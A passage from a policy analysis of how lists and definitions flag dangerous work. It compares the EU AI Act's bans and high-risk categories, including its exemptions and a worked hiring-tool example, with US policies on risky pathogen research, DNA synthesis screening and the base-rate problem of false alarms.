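The paper is theoretical and reports no trial of these categories, but an imaginary case shows how hard it would be for two people to apply them with the same result, even if neither clearly misread the list. Suppose a hospital research team adapts a small, freely available model to summarise discharge letters, and two colleagues must decide which categories the project meets. One asks what the project adds to existing dangers and ticks none. The other goes by the wording and ticks three, because the model was cheap to adapt, doctors will come to rely on it, and it may put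 subtle errors into medical statements, which Grinbaum and Adomaitis mention specifically.

They disagree because the translation changed what the categories describe. Each biology category describes something an experiment does, such as making a virus spread more easily. Most of the translated categories describe what language models in general can do, so nearly any project that uses one could qualify. Grinbaum and Adomaitis come close to this conclusion when they write that research on language models and generative AI can be considered dual-use research of concern. Two readers who accept this will always agree, because both will flag every project.

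The categories also overlap. Cyberattacks or phishing appear in at least three of the seven, so two people who both flagged a phishing tool might record different reasons. The translation also dropped the biological immunity entry's exception for work with a clinical or agricultural justification, leaving its counterpart with no exceptions.

Restoring the comparison with what existed before could fix some of this. An entry might cover any project that makes a model measurably better at writing successful phishing emails than models already available to the public. The two colleagues could then run the same test and compare scores. Grinbaum and Adomaitis recommend some of the necessary tools, including standard benchmarks for intentional abuse and independent testers who try to draw harmful behaviour out of a model. The entry on society's growing reliance would be much harder to fix, because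 no single project causes that reliance.

They wanted a consistent sorting method, but they also value the label as a political sign that governments recognise how deeply language models affect society. A label can serve that purpose even if it doesn't distinguish one project from another, which a flagging system must do.

### The European Union's bans and its list of high-risk uses

The AI Act names particular tasks, which makes it much easier for two readers to agree on whether a use is covered. Its two main lists are Article 5, which covers prohibited practices, and Annex III, which covers uses allowed under special duties.

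Article 5 prohibits:

- manipulating people, or exploiting their age, disability or social or economic situation, in ways likely to cause significant harm;
- scoring people on their social behaviour or personality, if the score leads to unjustified treatment or to bad treatment in an unrelated setting;
- predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile or an assessment of personality;
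- building facial-recognition databases by collecting faces indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras;
- inferring people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons;
- using biometric data to infer race, political opinions, religion or sexual orientation, among other traits;
- identifying people in public in real time for law enforcement, except in cases such as a search for a missing person or an imminent threat to life.

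Since 2 December 2026 it has also banned AI that makes sexual images of children or, without their consent, of real people.

Some uses that escape a ban are still on the high-risk list. An employer may not use AI to read emotions from workers' faces, except for safety reasons. A system used under that exception, or by a shop on its customers, is generally high-risk instead of prohibited. Under the Commission's draft, the way a person types counts as biometric data but the words they type do not, so the high-risk entry does not cover a system that infers emotions only from text.

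Annex III has 25 entries under its eight headings:

1. biometrics, including recognising people at a distance and reading their emotions;
2. critical infrastructure, meaning safety components in digital networks, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity;
3. education, including admissions, marking and the detection of cheating in tests;
4. employment, from job advertisements and hiring to promotion, monitoring and dismissal;
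5. essential services, including public benefits, credit scores, life and health insurance, and emergency calls;
6. law enforcement, including lie detectors and estimates of whether someone will reoffend;
7. migration, asylum and border control, including the examination of visa and asylum applications;
8. justice and democracy, including help for judges in applying the law and systems meant to influence votes.

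The list is exhaustive, so a system that serves none of these purposes isn't high-risk under Annex III, even if it has other problems. AI in products such as lifts, toys and medical devices can also be high-risk under a separate part of the Act, depending on the safety laws for those products.

A high-risk system remains legal, but its provider, the organisation that develops it and puts it on the market under its own name, must manage the risks, meet standards for data, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible. These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, published nine days earlier in the EU's Official Journal, postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss (2026). For AI in regulated products, the new date is 2 August 2028. So no one has yet seen how well providers classify their own systems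 when the classification determines whether the full duties apply.

### The four exemptions

A use can match an entry in Annex III and still pose little danger. Scheduling job interviews, for instance, is part of recruitment but hardly affects who gets the job. Article 6(3) of the Act therefore exempts systems that don't pose a significant risk of harm. A system qualifies if it meets any one of four conditions, which the table applies to hiring. Most of the examples come from the Commission's draft guidelines, but those for completed human work are adapted from the draft's general examples.

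| Exemption | A hiring tool that could qualify | A hiring tool that could not |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Schedules interviews around people's calendars | Scores applicants' answers and ranks them |
| Improves the result of completed human work | Marks contradictions in a recruiter's finished report | Replaces the recruiter's conclusion with a different one |
| Detects patterns in past decisions | Audits old hiring decisions using anonymised records | Does the same while evaluating the interviewers' personal characteristics |
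| Preparatory task | Converts applications to a single file format | Writes competence profiles that affect who is shortlisted |

The exemptions work as a second list inside the first. Although the Act refers to significant risk in general terms, the European Commission holds that there is no separate assessment of risk. A system that meets one of the conditions is exempt even if some risk remains, and a provider whose system meets none of them cannot get an exemption by arguing that it is safe. This makes decisions more predictable, but it also flags some harmless systems that fit no exemption.

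A system that falls under Annex III and profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the four exemptions. The Act takes its definition of profiling from EU data protection law, and the Commission divides it into three parts. The processing must be automated, it must use personal data, and its aim must be to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or performance at work. Grouping people by age, sex or height is not necessarily profiling, because it need not involve a prediction or judgment. The rule applies no matter who is profiled, so the tool in the table that evaluates interviewers loses its exemption because it profiles recruiters, even if it doesn't assess applicants.

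Providers decide for themselves whether an exemption applies. Before a system goes on the market, they must document what it is for, which entry it matches, which exemption they rely on and why it does no profiling. National authorities can ask for this documentation at any time. If they find that a provider misclassified a system to avoid the duties, they can impose penalties.

Under Article 49(2) of the amended Act, providers must still register exempted systems in an EU database. The Commission proposed dropping this duty in November 2025, but Paul, Weiss report that the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, kept a simplified version after the EU's data protection authorities objected. For many exempted systems, prospective buyers can therefore see that the provider has claimed an exemption. Entries for systems in law enforcement, migration and border control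 go into a section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can open.

The database still has a gap. Providers must register a system if they think it matches an entry but qualifies for an exemption, but not if they think it matches no entry. Under the US biology policy of 2026, even scientists who see no danger must sign a negative attestation. The European rule creates much less paperwork, but it leaves no record of the most important mistake, failing to notice that a system belongs on the list.

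### How the Commission can change the list

Article 7 lets the Commission amend Annex III through a delegated act, a legal measure that it adopts itself under powers granted by the legislation. The Parliament or the Council can object, but they don't have to pass a new law. To add or modify a use, the Commission must find that two conditions hold:

- the use belongs to one of the eight existing areas;
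- its risk to health, safety or fundamental rights is at least equal to that of systems already in Annex III.

The Act gives eleven criteria for judging the risk. They include how many people use or are likely to use the system, how far it acts on its own, whether it has already caused harm, how severe the harm could be, and whether it would be reversible. The Commission must also consider the system's benefits, whether affected people can realistically opt out, whether they are in a weak position compared with the user, and how well existing law protects them.

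This case-by-case review covers categories of use rather than individual systems. Past harm is only one of the criteria, so the Commission can add a use before it has harmed anyone.

The power doesn't cover uses outside the eight areas, which need new legislation, as the bans of July 2026 did. Within those areas, a new use is compared with existing entries, but Annex III includes both software that detects cheating in exams and software that decides which emergency patients to treat first. The Act doesn't specify which of these a new use has to match, so people could choose the more serious comparison to keep the list short or the milder one to make it longer.

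To remove a use from Annex III, the Commission must find that the system no longer poses significant risks and that the deletion would not reduce the overall level of protection. It can also add or change exemptions if it has concrete and reliable evidence that harmless systems are on the list, and it must delete an exemption if similar evidence shows that this is necessary to maintain protection. It has no similar duty to add a dangerous use. It must review the list every year, but Article 7 lets it choose whether to act on what it finds.

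### How the draft guidelines read the list

Short entries leave a lot open to interpretation, and the Act required the European Commission to publish guidelines with practical examples by 2 February 2026. The Commission published a draft on 19 May, more than three months late. It extended the consultation deadline from 23 June to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year, according to the compliance company Secure Privacy (2026). No final version appears to have come out by the first week of December.

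The guidelines won't be binding even then, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But national authorities will probably start from them, so the draft is the best available indication of how officials will apply the list.

For hiring, the draft interprets the entries broadly and the exemptions narrowly. "Evaluating candidates" covers any assessment of their suitability, merit or potential, and a system counts if it appreciably influences the hiring decision, even if it doesn't make it. William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), a law firm's analysis, argues that the Commission resisted pressure to interpret the high-risk category expansively. That is true for many household devices, where a failure would cause only discomfort or a higher energy bill, but it describes the pages on recruitment poorly.

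Three of the draft's general positions make the list harder to avoid. First, adding a human reviewer doesn't take a system off the list. Whether a system is high-risk depends on its purpose, and human oversight is one of the duties that follow from being high-risk, so a provider can't use it to escape those duties. The reviewer's role matters only as evidence of the system's task, for example by showing that the system just polishes work a person has already finished.

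Second, a provider can't avoid the label by splitting a system into harmless-looking parts. If the parts together influence a decision about someone in a listed use, the Commission treats them as one system. The same applies to AI agents that carry out linked actions. A part keeps its exemption only if it is genuinely separable and its output doesn't materially influence the decision.

The third position concerns general-purpose systems, which are hard to place on a list of purposes because their providers sell them for almost anything. The European Commission proposes to treat such a system as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly useful and doesn't consistently exclude the high-risk uses, especially where those uses are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding a use in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising or examples promote it. This would close an easy loophole, but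 the same model could be high-risk or not depending on how carefully its provider words the marketing material.

The examples should do more than the definitions to help readers agree. Much of the text depends on words such as "appreciably", "meaningfully" and "materially", which people will interpret differently. The draft also has some apparent inconsistencies. It exempts a tool that organises CVs in a searchable database as a "narrow procedural task", but cites the paragraph on preparatory tasks. It also counts sole traders as natural persons, whose credit scoring is a high-risk use, but then gives an example in which scoring the owner of an unincorporated business isn't high-risk if the system uses only business data. A careful reader can reconcile these two statements, but a busy reader might classify the same credit tool either way.

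### Sorting job applications by date and by fit

Suppose a company sells employers a tool that sorts job applications by arrival time. The company later adds a feature that sorts them by how well each applicant is likely to suit the job.

The date version may not count as AI under the Act, which covers systems that infer from their input how to produce an output. A short program that reads the time stamps and sorts them follows a rule that a programmer wrote. If the tool isn't AI, the Act's high-risk rules don't apply, and the company has nothing to register. That could change if the tool used a language model to find the dates in scanned letters and forwarded emails.

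If it does, the next step is to check Annex III, where one of the employment entries covers systems that "analyse and filter job applications". The Commission treats even scheduling interviews and acknowledging applications as covered by the employment entry, and then exempts them. It would probably treat a date sorter the same way.

The obvious exemption is for a narrow procedural task. In the draft, a system that sorts school applications by the grade applied for can use it, because the system doesn't evaluate the children. A system that attributes "a score or ranking" to information probably can't. Putting applications in date order is literally a ranking, but in the draft's example about visa files, the only problems are ranking "in a manner that evaluates" and hiding or filtering out documents. The date sorter should therefore be exempt as long as the recruiter sees every application.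 If it hid everything after the first hundred, it would determine whose application gets read, and the exemption would be very hard to defend.

The tool does not profile applicants either. An application contains personal data, but the tool uses its arrival time only to put it in a queue, not to judge the applicant. The company writes up its assessment, registers the tool as exempt and avoids the other high-risk duties.

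Sorting by predicted fit changes almost every answer. Assume that the new feature learned from the CVs of people whom employers hired in the past. It is then clearly an AI system, and it closely resembles the draft's first example of a high-risk hiring tool, which ranks candidates or gives them labels such as "high fit" and "low fit". None of the four exemptions applies:

- a ranking by suitability is more than a narrow procedural task;
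- the recruiter has not yet completed any assessment for the tool to improve;
- the tool assesses new applicants instead of looking for patterns in past decisions;
- an evaluation of a specific applicant is more than preparation.

Even if one of them did fit, the full duties would still apply because the tool does profiling: it uses personal data to predict how someone will perform at work. The company may still sell the tool, but it must meet those duties from 2 December 2027, even though a recruiter makes the final choice.

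The company might try to keep the exemption by leaving the applications in date order and using predicted fit only to arrange those that arrived on the same day, but the tool would still be evaluating applicants. It could also sell the date sorter and the predictor as separate modules, but the Commission would assess them together if their combined output influenced the decision. If the company sold only the date sorter and an employer added the prediction, the employer could become the provider of a high-risk system and take on the provider's duties.

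The same prediction can also fall outside the list. The draft doesn't count it as recruitment when job seekers use the software to rank vacancies by how well they match their own skills and only they see the results. The calculation may be nearly identical, but the person being assessed is now the user.

Two people who had read the draft would probably agree on these cases. Sorting by years of experience is harder to classify. Under the draft, software that displays a candidate's unaltered employment history may fall outside the entry, since it only presents facts. But a tool is high-risk if it searches for people who meet a recruiter's criteria, such as years of experience, and produces a shortlist. A tool that sorts by experience without removing anyone lies between the two. Because the Commission wants the exemptions read narrowly, high-risk is the safer classification, but a provider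 could reasonably argue that the recruiter chose the criterion and the tool only counted the years.

### The lists that AI developers publish

AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic also publish lists, in the form of usage policies. These forbid customers to use their models to develop weapons or break into other people's computers, among other things. Annex III includes neither use. It mainly covers organisations that make decisions about people, while these prohibitions target users who set out to do harm. A program that predicts whether job applicants will suit a role and one that writes malicious code are both worth flagging, but someone using only one kind of list could easily miss one of them.

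The companies also apply their lists at a later stage. Under the Act, a provider classifies a product by its stated purpose before selling it. A developer that runs its own model can check requests as they arrive, as Anthropic does with its classifiers. This gives it some evidence of how people use the model, although it usually doesn't know who they are or what they will do with the answers.

A company can also change its list faster, since it doesn't have to satisfy legal conditions like those of Article 7. This helps when a new danger appears, but the company can delete an entry just as easily, and outsiders have no criteria like the Act's for challenging the decision.

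Under the Commission's draft, these policies would have some legal effect in Europe. For example, a usage policy that rules out hiring would help keep a general-purpose system off the high-risk list, but only if the company's contracts, documentation and advertising also ruled out hiring.

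## How dangerous uses fall outside a list

A list can miss a dangerous use for four main reasons. The use may be closely related to something on the list but not listed itself, or it may be a danger that nobody thought to include. The rule may depend on the purpose someone declares, or it may not cover the person or activity at all. Some of these misses involve evasion, but in most of the cases below, people were open about what they were doing and the rule didn't cover it.

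### Close relatives of listed items

In 2001 Australian scientists reported that they had accidentally made mousepox, a virus of mice, far more deadly. They had given the virus a gene that affects the immune system while trying to develop a contraceptive vaccine to control wild mice (Morse, 2025, *Grand challenge in biosafety and biosecurity*). The altered virus killed mice that were genetically resistant to mousepox, as well as 60% of those vaccinated against it. Some people feared that the 2001 paper could serve as a blueprint for a smallpox virus that vaccination wouldn't stop.

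The two-part test that the US government adopted 11 years later would not have flagged a repeat of the experiment. In *Improved understanding of biorisk for research involving microbial modification*, Godbold, Hewitt and colleagues (2023) match the result to three of the test's seven listed effects, because it made the virus more harmful, disrupted immunity and left the mice more susceptible. But a project also had to involve one of 15 named agents, which included both forms of the smallpox virus but not mousepox. Officials had based the list of agents on the top tier of the federal select agent list, which mainly controls who may keep and handle dangerous microbes. Mousepox did not belong there because it poses little danger to people. The experiment was alarming because of what someone might learn from it about a related virus.

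Horsepox, another relative of smallpox, was also missing from the list of 15 agents. In 2018 researchers reported building an infectious horsepox virus from synthetic DNA. Horsepox's absence from the list would have been enough for the project to pass the test. Morse notes that a US drug company had paid for the work, so the federal rules would not have applied even if horsepox had been listed.

Britain's three largest funders of life science use the same list of effects as the United States, but Godbold and colleagues report that they apply it to all life-science research, whatever the organism. Researchers with a proposal like the mousepox one would therefore at least have had to answer the right question, whether anyone could expect the altered virus to be worse. The drawback is that researchers who work on harmless organisms have to answer it too.

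The EU's list of high-risk AI uses has similar gaps. Annex III of the AI Act includes software that assesses risk and sets prices for life and health insurance. It doesn't include software that does the same for car insurance, though that software may use much of the same personal data, and a driver it wrongly prices out of cover could lose a job. This harm is far smaller than what an altered pox virus could do, but it falls outside the list in the same way.

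### Dangers that nobody had listed

Mirror organisms, built from mirror images of natural biological molecules, are still hypothetical. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes mirror molecules on their own as promising drugs, because they are more stable and provoke less of an immune response. But in December 2024, 38 scientists warned that living mirror organisms could probably evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants and cause widespread lethal infections.

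Mirror organisms don't exist, so a list of known pathogens could not have included them. The U.S. Government added them to its policy in a footnote in July 2026. No government had yet passed a law against the research, and scientists disagreed about a ban, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site 虎嗅网.

In AI, the clearest example is software that turns ordinary photographs of real people into sexual images. *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026), written by the law firm CMS and promoted by Microsoft, explains the two prohibitions that the EU added in 2026. One covers realistic sexual or intimate images, video and audio of an identifiable person who has not explicitly consented. The other covers sexual material involving children, even if it is wholly synthetic.

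Legislators could have known about the danger of apps like DeepNude when they drafted the AI Act, although the CMS lawyers describe such dangers as "unknown unknowns" that legislators could not fully anticipate. Press reports about DeepNude caused a public outcry in June 2019, and its maker withdrew it within days. The Commission didn't propose the AI Act until April 2021, and the version that legislators adopted in June 2024 still had no entry for such apps. Legislators may have underestimated how cheap and common the apps would become.

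| Danger | First public alarm | Rule that named it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| H7N9 bird flu | April 2013, reports of deaths in China | August 2013, US funding framework | About 4 months |
| Mirror organisms | December 2024, warning by 38 scientists | July 2026, US funding policy | About 19 months |
| Apps that make sexual images of real people | June 2019, outcry over DeepNude | 2 December 2026, EU prohibition applies | About 7 years and 5 months |

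Three cases can't establish a typical delay, and which event counts as the "first alarm" is partly a matter of choice. Still, the quickest change only required officials to add a name to an existing framework, while the slowest required legislators to agree on a new kind of prohibition. The EU figure also overstates how long people went without any legal protection, since a 2011 EU directive already defined child sexual abuse material broadly enough to include realistic synthetic images. The AI Act added a rule for the systems that make such images.

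The new entries also miss closely related dangerous uses. A convincing fake video of someone taking a bribe could end a career, but these two prohibitions don't cover it because it is neither sexual nor intimate.

### Rules that depend on a declared purpose

The mousepox scientists truthfully said that they wanted to control mice. A rule based on purpose would have given reviewers little reason to flag their work. The 2017 exemption for vaccine and surveillance work was based on purpose in this way. Epstein notes that after the 2024 policy removed the exemption, such work was still "typically" outside the policy's scope, but researchers had to watch for results that would bring it within scope.

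The AI Act's high-risk list still relies mainly on the purpose the provider states for a system. This works reasonably well for a product with one job, but the provider of a general-purpose system may not know how customers will use it. CMS gives the example of Microsoft's assistant, Copilot. A recruiter who uses it to summarise CVs, and then assesses each candidate personally, has not changed its purpose. But if the recruiting team uses a related Microsoft tool to build an agent that scores and shortlists candidates, the employer may become the provider of a high-risk system.

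The law does cover the second use, but whether it gets flagged now depends on the employer, because Microsoft classified its product before the agent existed. The recruiting team may think of the agent as a shortcut rather than a new AI system, and may never ask a lawyer. If so, the use goes unflagged even though the list clearly includes it.

CMS explains that providers decide for themselves whether one of the Act's exemptions applies and no longer have to publish their reasoning. A rejected job applicant can therefore see only that the provider has claimed an exemption.

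The EU's new prohibitions cover the provider of an image generator if it designed the system to make the forbidden images. They also cover the provider if such images are a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result and it has not taken adequate precautions. Declaring an innocent purpose is therefore no defence. But the provider has to predict how people will misuse its product, and someone has to decide which precautions are adequate.

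### People and activities left out of scope

Sometimes a rule describes a danger well but doesn't apply to the person creating it. Every US policy on dangerous pathogen research so far has worked through federal funding, and Morse estimates that the government provides less than half of life-science funding. A working group is to explore how to manage the risks of privately funded work.

In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, Hayley Severance and Jake Jordan describe a similar problem with orders for synthetic DNA. Under a policy of 5 November 2026, recipients of federal life-science funding must buy only from certified suppliers, which have to screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA. Suppliers that also have private customers may choose to screen everyone, but they don't have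 to. Those with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening.

The 2026 policy on pathogens generally doesn't restrict purely computational research until someone proposes to make the designed agent. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* reports that the White House will convene a group to monitor work that combines AI and biology. The policy gives this group no stated power to flag or stop a project.

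There is a good argument for this exclusion, since a design in a computer file can't infect anyone and a rule for all biological software would cover an enormous amount of ordinary research. But the designs are becoming more capable. Chan and colleagues describe how researchers used AI models to generate complete genomes for phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the genomes worked. No published study has taken a new human pathogen from AI design through to laboratory tests.

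The exclusion of computational research also fits awkwardly with the rest of the policy. The U.S. Government's definition of serious societal harm includes an "information hazard", meaning knowledge that could itself lead to harm. That definition might well have covered the mousepox paper. Yet computational research, which produces information, needs no review of this kind until someone proposes to build the result. By then several people may have the design, including some at a privately funded laboratory that the policy does not cover.

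The AI Act also leaves out some people and some older systems. Its duties for "deployers", the people and organisations that use AI systems, don't cover personal, non-professional use. If a man makes sexual images of a neighbour at home, his conduct is a matter for other laws, and the AI Act works mainly through the company behind the app. According to CMS, a provider that lawfully puts a high-risk system on the market before the duties for such systems begin can keep selling the same model without meeting them, as long as the design doesn't change. The firm calls this a "strategically valuable opportunity" for businesses.

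### Two gaps in the 2024 wording

Small choices of wording can also create gaps. Epstein found two such gaps in the 2024 policy's category for pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential, and thought changing a word or two would close each.

| What the wording missed | Wording in 2024 | Epstein's change |
|---|---|---|
| Turning a harmless microbe into a pandemic pathogen | "any pathogen" | "any microorganism" |
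| Creating a pandemic pathogen that isn't a modified version of anything | "eradicated or extinct" | "novel, eradicated, or extinct" |

The trigger covered changes to "any pathogen", so a project that started with a non-pathogenic organism fell outside it, however dangerous the result. The policy also covered re-creating an extinct pandemic pathogen, but not creating one that had never existed. Epstein mentions mirror organisms and pathogens designed with AI as possible examples. He did not expect either gap to matter soon and proposed closing both "at least for logical completeness".

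The advisory board had already identified this danger. The last of its original seven categories, which Morse reproduces, includes generating "a novel pathogenic agent or toxin". The government adopted its list of effects in 2012, and the corresponding entry covered only eradicated or extinct agents. The published rules contain no explanation for the change.

The 2026 policy mostly closes the first gap because its definition of a biological agent isn't limited to pathogens. A reader who insists on a narrow interpretation could still argue that a harmless microbe isn't an agent until someone has altered it.

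The second gap is still partly open. The seventh outcome again refers to an "eradicated or extinct" agent, without "novel". A footnote adds mirror organisms to the first outcome, which concerns making an agent's consequences worse. Officials added the example that had alarmed people but left out "novel", the general word that would have covered it. Any other kind of novel agent would be covered only if it fit another outcome, and most of those describe changes to an existing agent.

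### Naming sequences instead of organisms

One way to address these misses is to make the entries more fine-grained. Instead of whole organisms, biologists can list "sequences of concern", stretches of genetic material that help cause disease or make a toxin. A sequence that disables part of the immune system can then trigger a flag in any microbe that carries it. This directly addresses the problem of close relatives, since two related viruses may share the dangerous sequences even if only one is on a list.

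Building such a list takes a lot of work. Godbold and colleagues went through thousands of papers and found thousands of candidates. They included a sequence if it would probably make another microbe better at causing disease. Researchers had demonstrated the same or a similar effect in a different microbe for only about 100 sequences, so most entries rest on the compilers' judgment. They make that judgment once, when they write the entry, rather than each time someone applies it.

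More specific list entries can also flag too much. The virus that causes COVID-19 makes about 27 proteins, and Godbold and colleagues count at least 24 that come from sequences of concern. Almost any project on the virus, including vaccine work, would involve one. They therefore suggest using the sequences to supplement the list of organisms and to help reviewers judge what an experiment might do.

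The government was slower to apply the idea than to adopt it on paper. Guidance from 2023 defined sequences of concern to include all those that contribute to disease or toxicity, "whether from regulated or unregulated agents", according to ASPR, the health department's preparedness office. But the 2024 framework at first required suppliers to look for sequences that best matched federally regulated agents, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. In November 2025, EBRC (2025), a consortium for engineering biology, was still asking for a definition that went beyond lists of organisms, and for money for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to work on it. The November 2026 policy makes NIST responsible for the list and the matching method, but only "subject to the availability of funding".

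A finer list for AI might name component skills, such as finding flaws in software, instead of whole products. It would have the same weakness as the protein count. A hospital's security tester needs nearly all the same skills as an extortion gang, so the list would flag both.

### Describing the effect instead of the thing

A functional definition handles new dangers better than a list because nobody has to name them in advance. It would have covered horsepox and mirror organisms if reviewers had expected serious harm from them. The mousepox experiment is a harder case because the scientists called their result "a complete surprise". Later critics, who already knew the result, argued that the available evidence "fully predicted" it. But if the scientists were sincere, they would have answered no if asked whether they expected such a result, and the experiment would have gone ahead unflagged.

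Funders can misjudge an outcome too. The National Institutes of Health did not expect the bat coronavirus experiments in Wuhan to produce viruses that were more transmissible or more virulent in humans. Godbold and colleagues report that some of the combined viruses were more virulent than the original in mice with human receptors. Results in mice don't always hold in people, so this doesn't settle whether the forecast was wrong, but it shows how much depended on the forecast. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which funds military research, turned down a proposal for similar work from the same organisation.

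The other drawback is vague wording. Some scientists who favour tighter regulation fear that the 2026 policy will complicate the rules instead of clarifying them, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). 虎嗅网 writes that Stanford epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long supported stricter oversight, told reporters the policy could turn out either too loose or too strict. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University went further and said it was meant to have a chilling effect on all infectious-disease research. Gronvall's claim about motive is hard to check, but Lipsitch's point follows from the text, because the policy doesn't define "substantial risk" and two agencies could read the term very differently.

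A law that binds everyone under threat of punishment needs more precise wording than a funding agency's rules. Epstein suggests a way to reach private laboratories without a new law. An existing statute lets the government control dangerous "select agents" regardless of who funds the work. Most entries on the list name a specific agent, but at least one describes a category, hybrids of two coronaviruses that result from deliberate manipulation. Officials could likewise add pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential, defined by how they spread and how much disease they cause. But a court could strike down that entry under the US Constitution's due process requirement if researchers can't tell from it what the law forbids.

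### Amending the list faster

The remaining reply is to keep the list and update it more often. Epstein points out that only a legislature can amend a statute, while an agency can revise its own regulations, so he recommends putting anything likely to change with the science into regulations. The EU has a similar division. The Commission can add high-risk uses within the existing areas, but a new prohibition needs legislation.

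Faster procedures would have saved little time for the sexual-image apps. The European Parliament approved the new prohibitions on 16 June 2026, and they applied from 2 December, less than six months later. The whole process took about a year, counting from November 2025, when the Commission proposed the wider package of amendments. More than six of the seven years had passed before that proposal, and a faster procedure would not have shortened them, because it helps only once someone with the power to start it decides to act.

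Synthetic DNA screening has an even longer history. Researchers made poliovirus from synthetic DNA in 2002, and the safeguards that followed grew out of "a progression of reactive steps" by government and private bodies (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*). The health department issued voluntary guidance in 2010. The latest policy, which the White House published 15 months after its own deadline, takes full effect only in October 2027.

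Regular reviews could catch some dangers before an outcry, but the intervals are long. The U.S. Government must review its pathogen and DNA policies at least every four years. NTI wants Congress to require a review of the DNA rules every two years.

Frequent changes also cause problems. Institutions must retrain staff and reassess projects each time, and a new rule may arrive before anyone has learned whether the old one worked, as happened with the 2024 policy. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists regulatory capture, in which an industry gains too much influence over its own rules, among the main challenges for DNA screening. Frequent technical revisions could make that worse, because companies have the resources to follow every draft and most members of the public don't. If officials can tighten a rule quickly, they can usually loosen it quickly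 too, and a future administration could revise either of the 2026 policies without asking Congress.

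## How harmless uses get caught

A rule broad enough to close the gaps in a list will also flag more harmless work. A list flags everything that shares a label, so an entry for anthrax covers a laboratory testing a vaccine as well as one making the bacterium harder to treat. An open standard such as "substantial risk" doesn't flag work by label, but people who can't tell what it covers may drop work that reviewers would have allowed.

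The second kind of overbreadth is much harder to measure, because a scientist who decides not to apply for a grant leaves no record. By contrast, someone whose project matches a list entry can complain, and an auditor can count the matches.

### Why most flags are false alarms

Suppose a company checks 10,000 AI uses against a list, and 20 of them are dangerous. The list catches 70% of the dangerous uses, which is 14, and wrongly flags 5% of the 9,980 harmless ones, which is 499. Under 3% of the 513 flags are correct. The numbers are invented, but something similar happens whenever dangerous uses are rare, because a small error rate across many harmless uses produces far more wrong flags than correct ones.

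| Dangerous uses flagged | Harmless uses flagged | Total flags | Share of flags that are correct | Dangerous uses missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 5% | 513 | 2.7% | 6 |
| 100% | 5% | 519 | 3.9% | 0 |
| 35% | 5% | 506 | 1.4% | 13 |
| 70% | 10% | 1,012 | 1.4% | 6 |
| 70% | 1% | 114 | 12% | 6 |
| 70% | 0.1% | 24 | 58% | 6 |

The ratio of correct flags to false alarms equals (20 ÷ 9,980) × (share of dangerous uses flagged ÷ share of harmless uses flagged). Halving the catch rate therefore lowers this ratio as much as doubling the false-alarm rate, so the third and fourth rows of the table have the same share of correct flags. If a list already catches 70% of dangerous uses, catching all of them would raise the share of correct flags only to 3.9%, while better wording might cut false alarms tenfold.

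The false-alarm rate matters more to people reviewing the flags, while potential victims have more reason to care about the catch rate. In every row with a 70% catch rate, six dangerous uses get through, however few false alarms there are.

### The suspended tuberculosis projects

In July 2025 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) suspended about 40 research awards under the executive order on dangerous gain-of-function research. Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for research on HIV, tuberculosis and hepatitis C, put the total at more than 40 and counted at least 22 on tuberculosis. An internal NIH review had identified the awards, as *Science*, *Nature* and the *Washington Post* reported that month. *Science* also obtained a letter in which Matthew Memoli, NIH's principal deputy director, listed another 172 awards for possible suspension.

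Twelve of the tuberculosis awards matched a single category in the order, research that makes a microbe resistant to treatment or helps it evade detection. According to Treatment Action Group, most of the suspended studies used common techniques to find the genes that let the tuberculosis bacterium resist antibiotics, survive treatment or escape the immune system, while others aimed to weaken it. A scientist looking for a resistance gene may well have to alter the gene and see what changes, so the category can cover ordinary research on drug resistance. 虎嗅网 reports that NIH also stopped some antibody research with no direct connection to a pathogen.

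NIH's own specialists had already taken a second look at such projects, which made some sense because an experiment on drug resistance could produce a more resistant strain. OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause* reproduces a statement in which NIH says that staff at its infectious-disease institute identified the projects that could fall under the definition, then "inappropriately" assessed which ones did, and shortened the list. Memoli ordered them to submit the full list for a temporary pause. Treatment Action Group, citing the *Washington Post*, says that this restored to the list nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that NIH reviewers had considered safe.

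The staff had flagged the projects and then judged them, but Memoli removed the judgment step. NIH says the executive order required this. Even so, projects were stopped for falling into a category that might have worked tolerably as a reason for closer review.

*The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research* (Britschgi, 2025) reports that critics of gain-of-function research, who wanted much tougher rules, also faulted the list. They objected that it included bacterial and fungal projects that posed minimal risk and almost no work on viruses. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, said that dozens of projects on SARS, MERS and bird flu viruses met the definition and should have been listed. He accused the officials responsible for virology of failing to report them. He inferred this from the projects' absence,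 but if he is even partly right, the suspensions covered many harmless projects and missed many dangerous ones. Even an overly broad definition can miss the main danger if the people applying it don't report the projects they have.

### The argument over the 2026 policy

According to 虎嗅网, the July 2026 policy largely keeps the wording of the executive order, so the suspensions are the best available preview of how officials might apply the policy. At the time, the American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2025) wrote to NIH's director on behalf of 40 organisations, warning that the suspensions would hamper the development of treatments and diagnostic tests.

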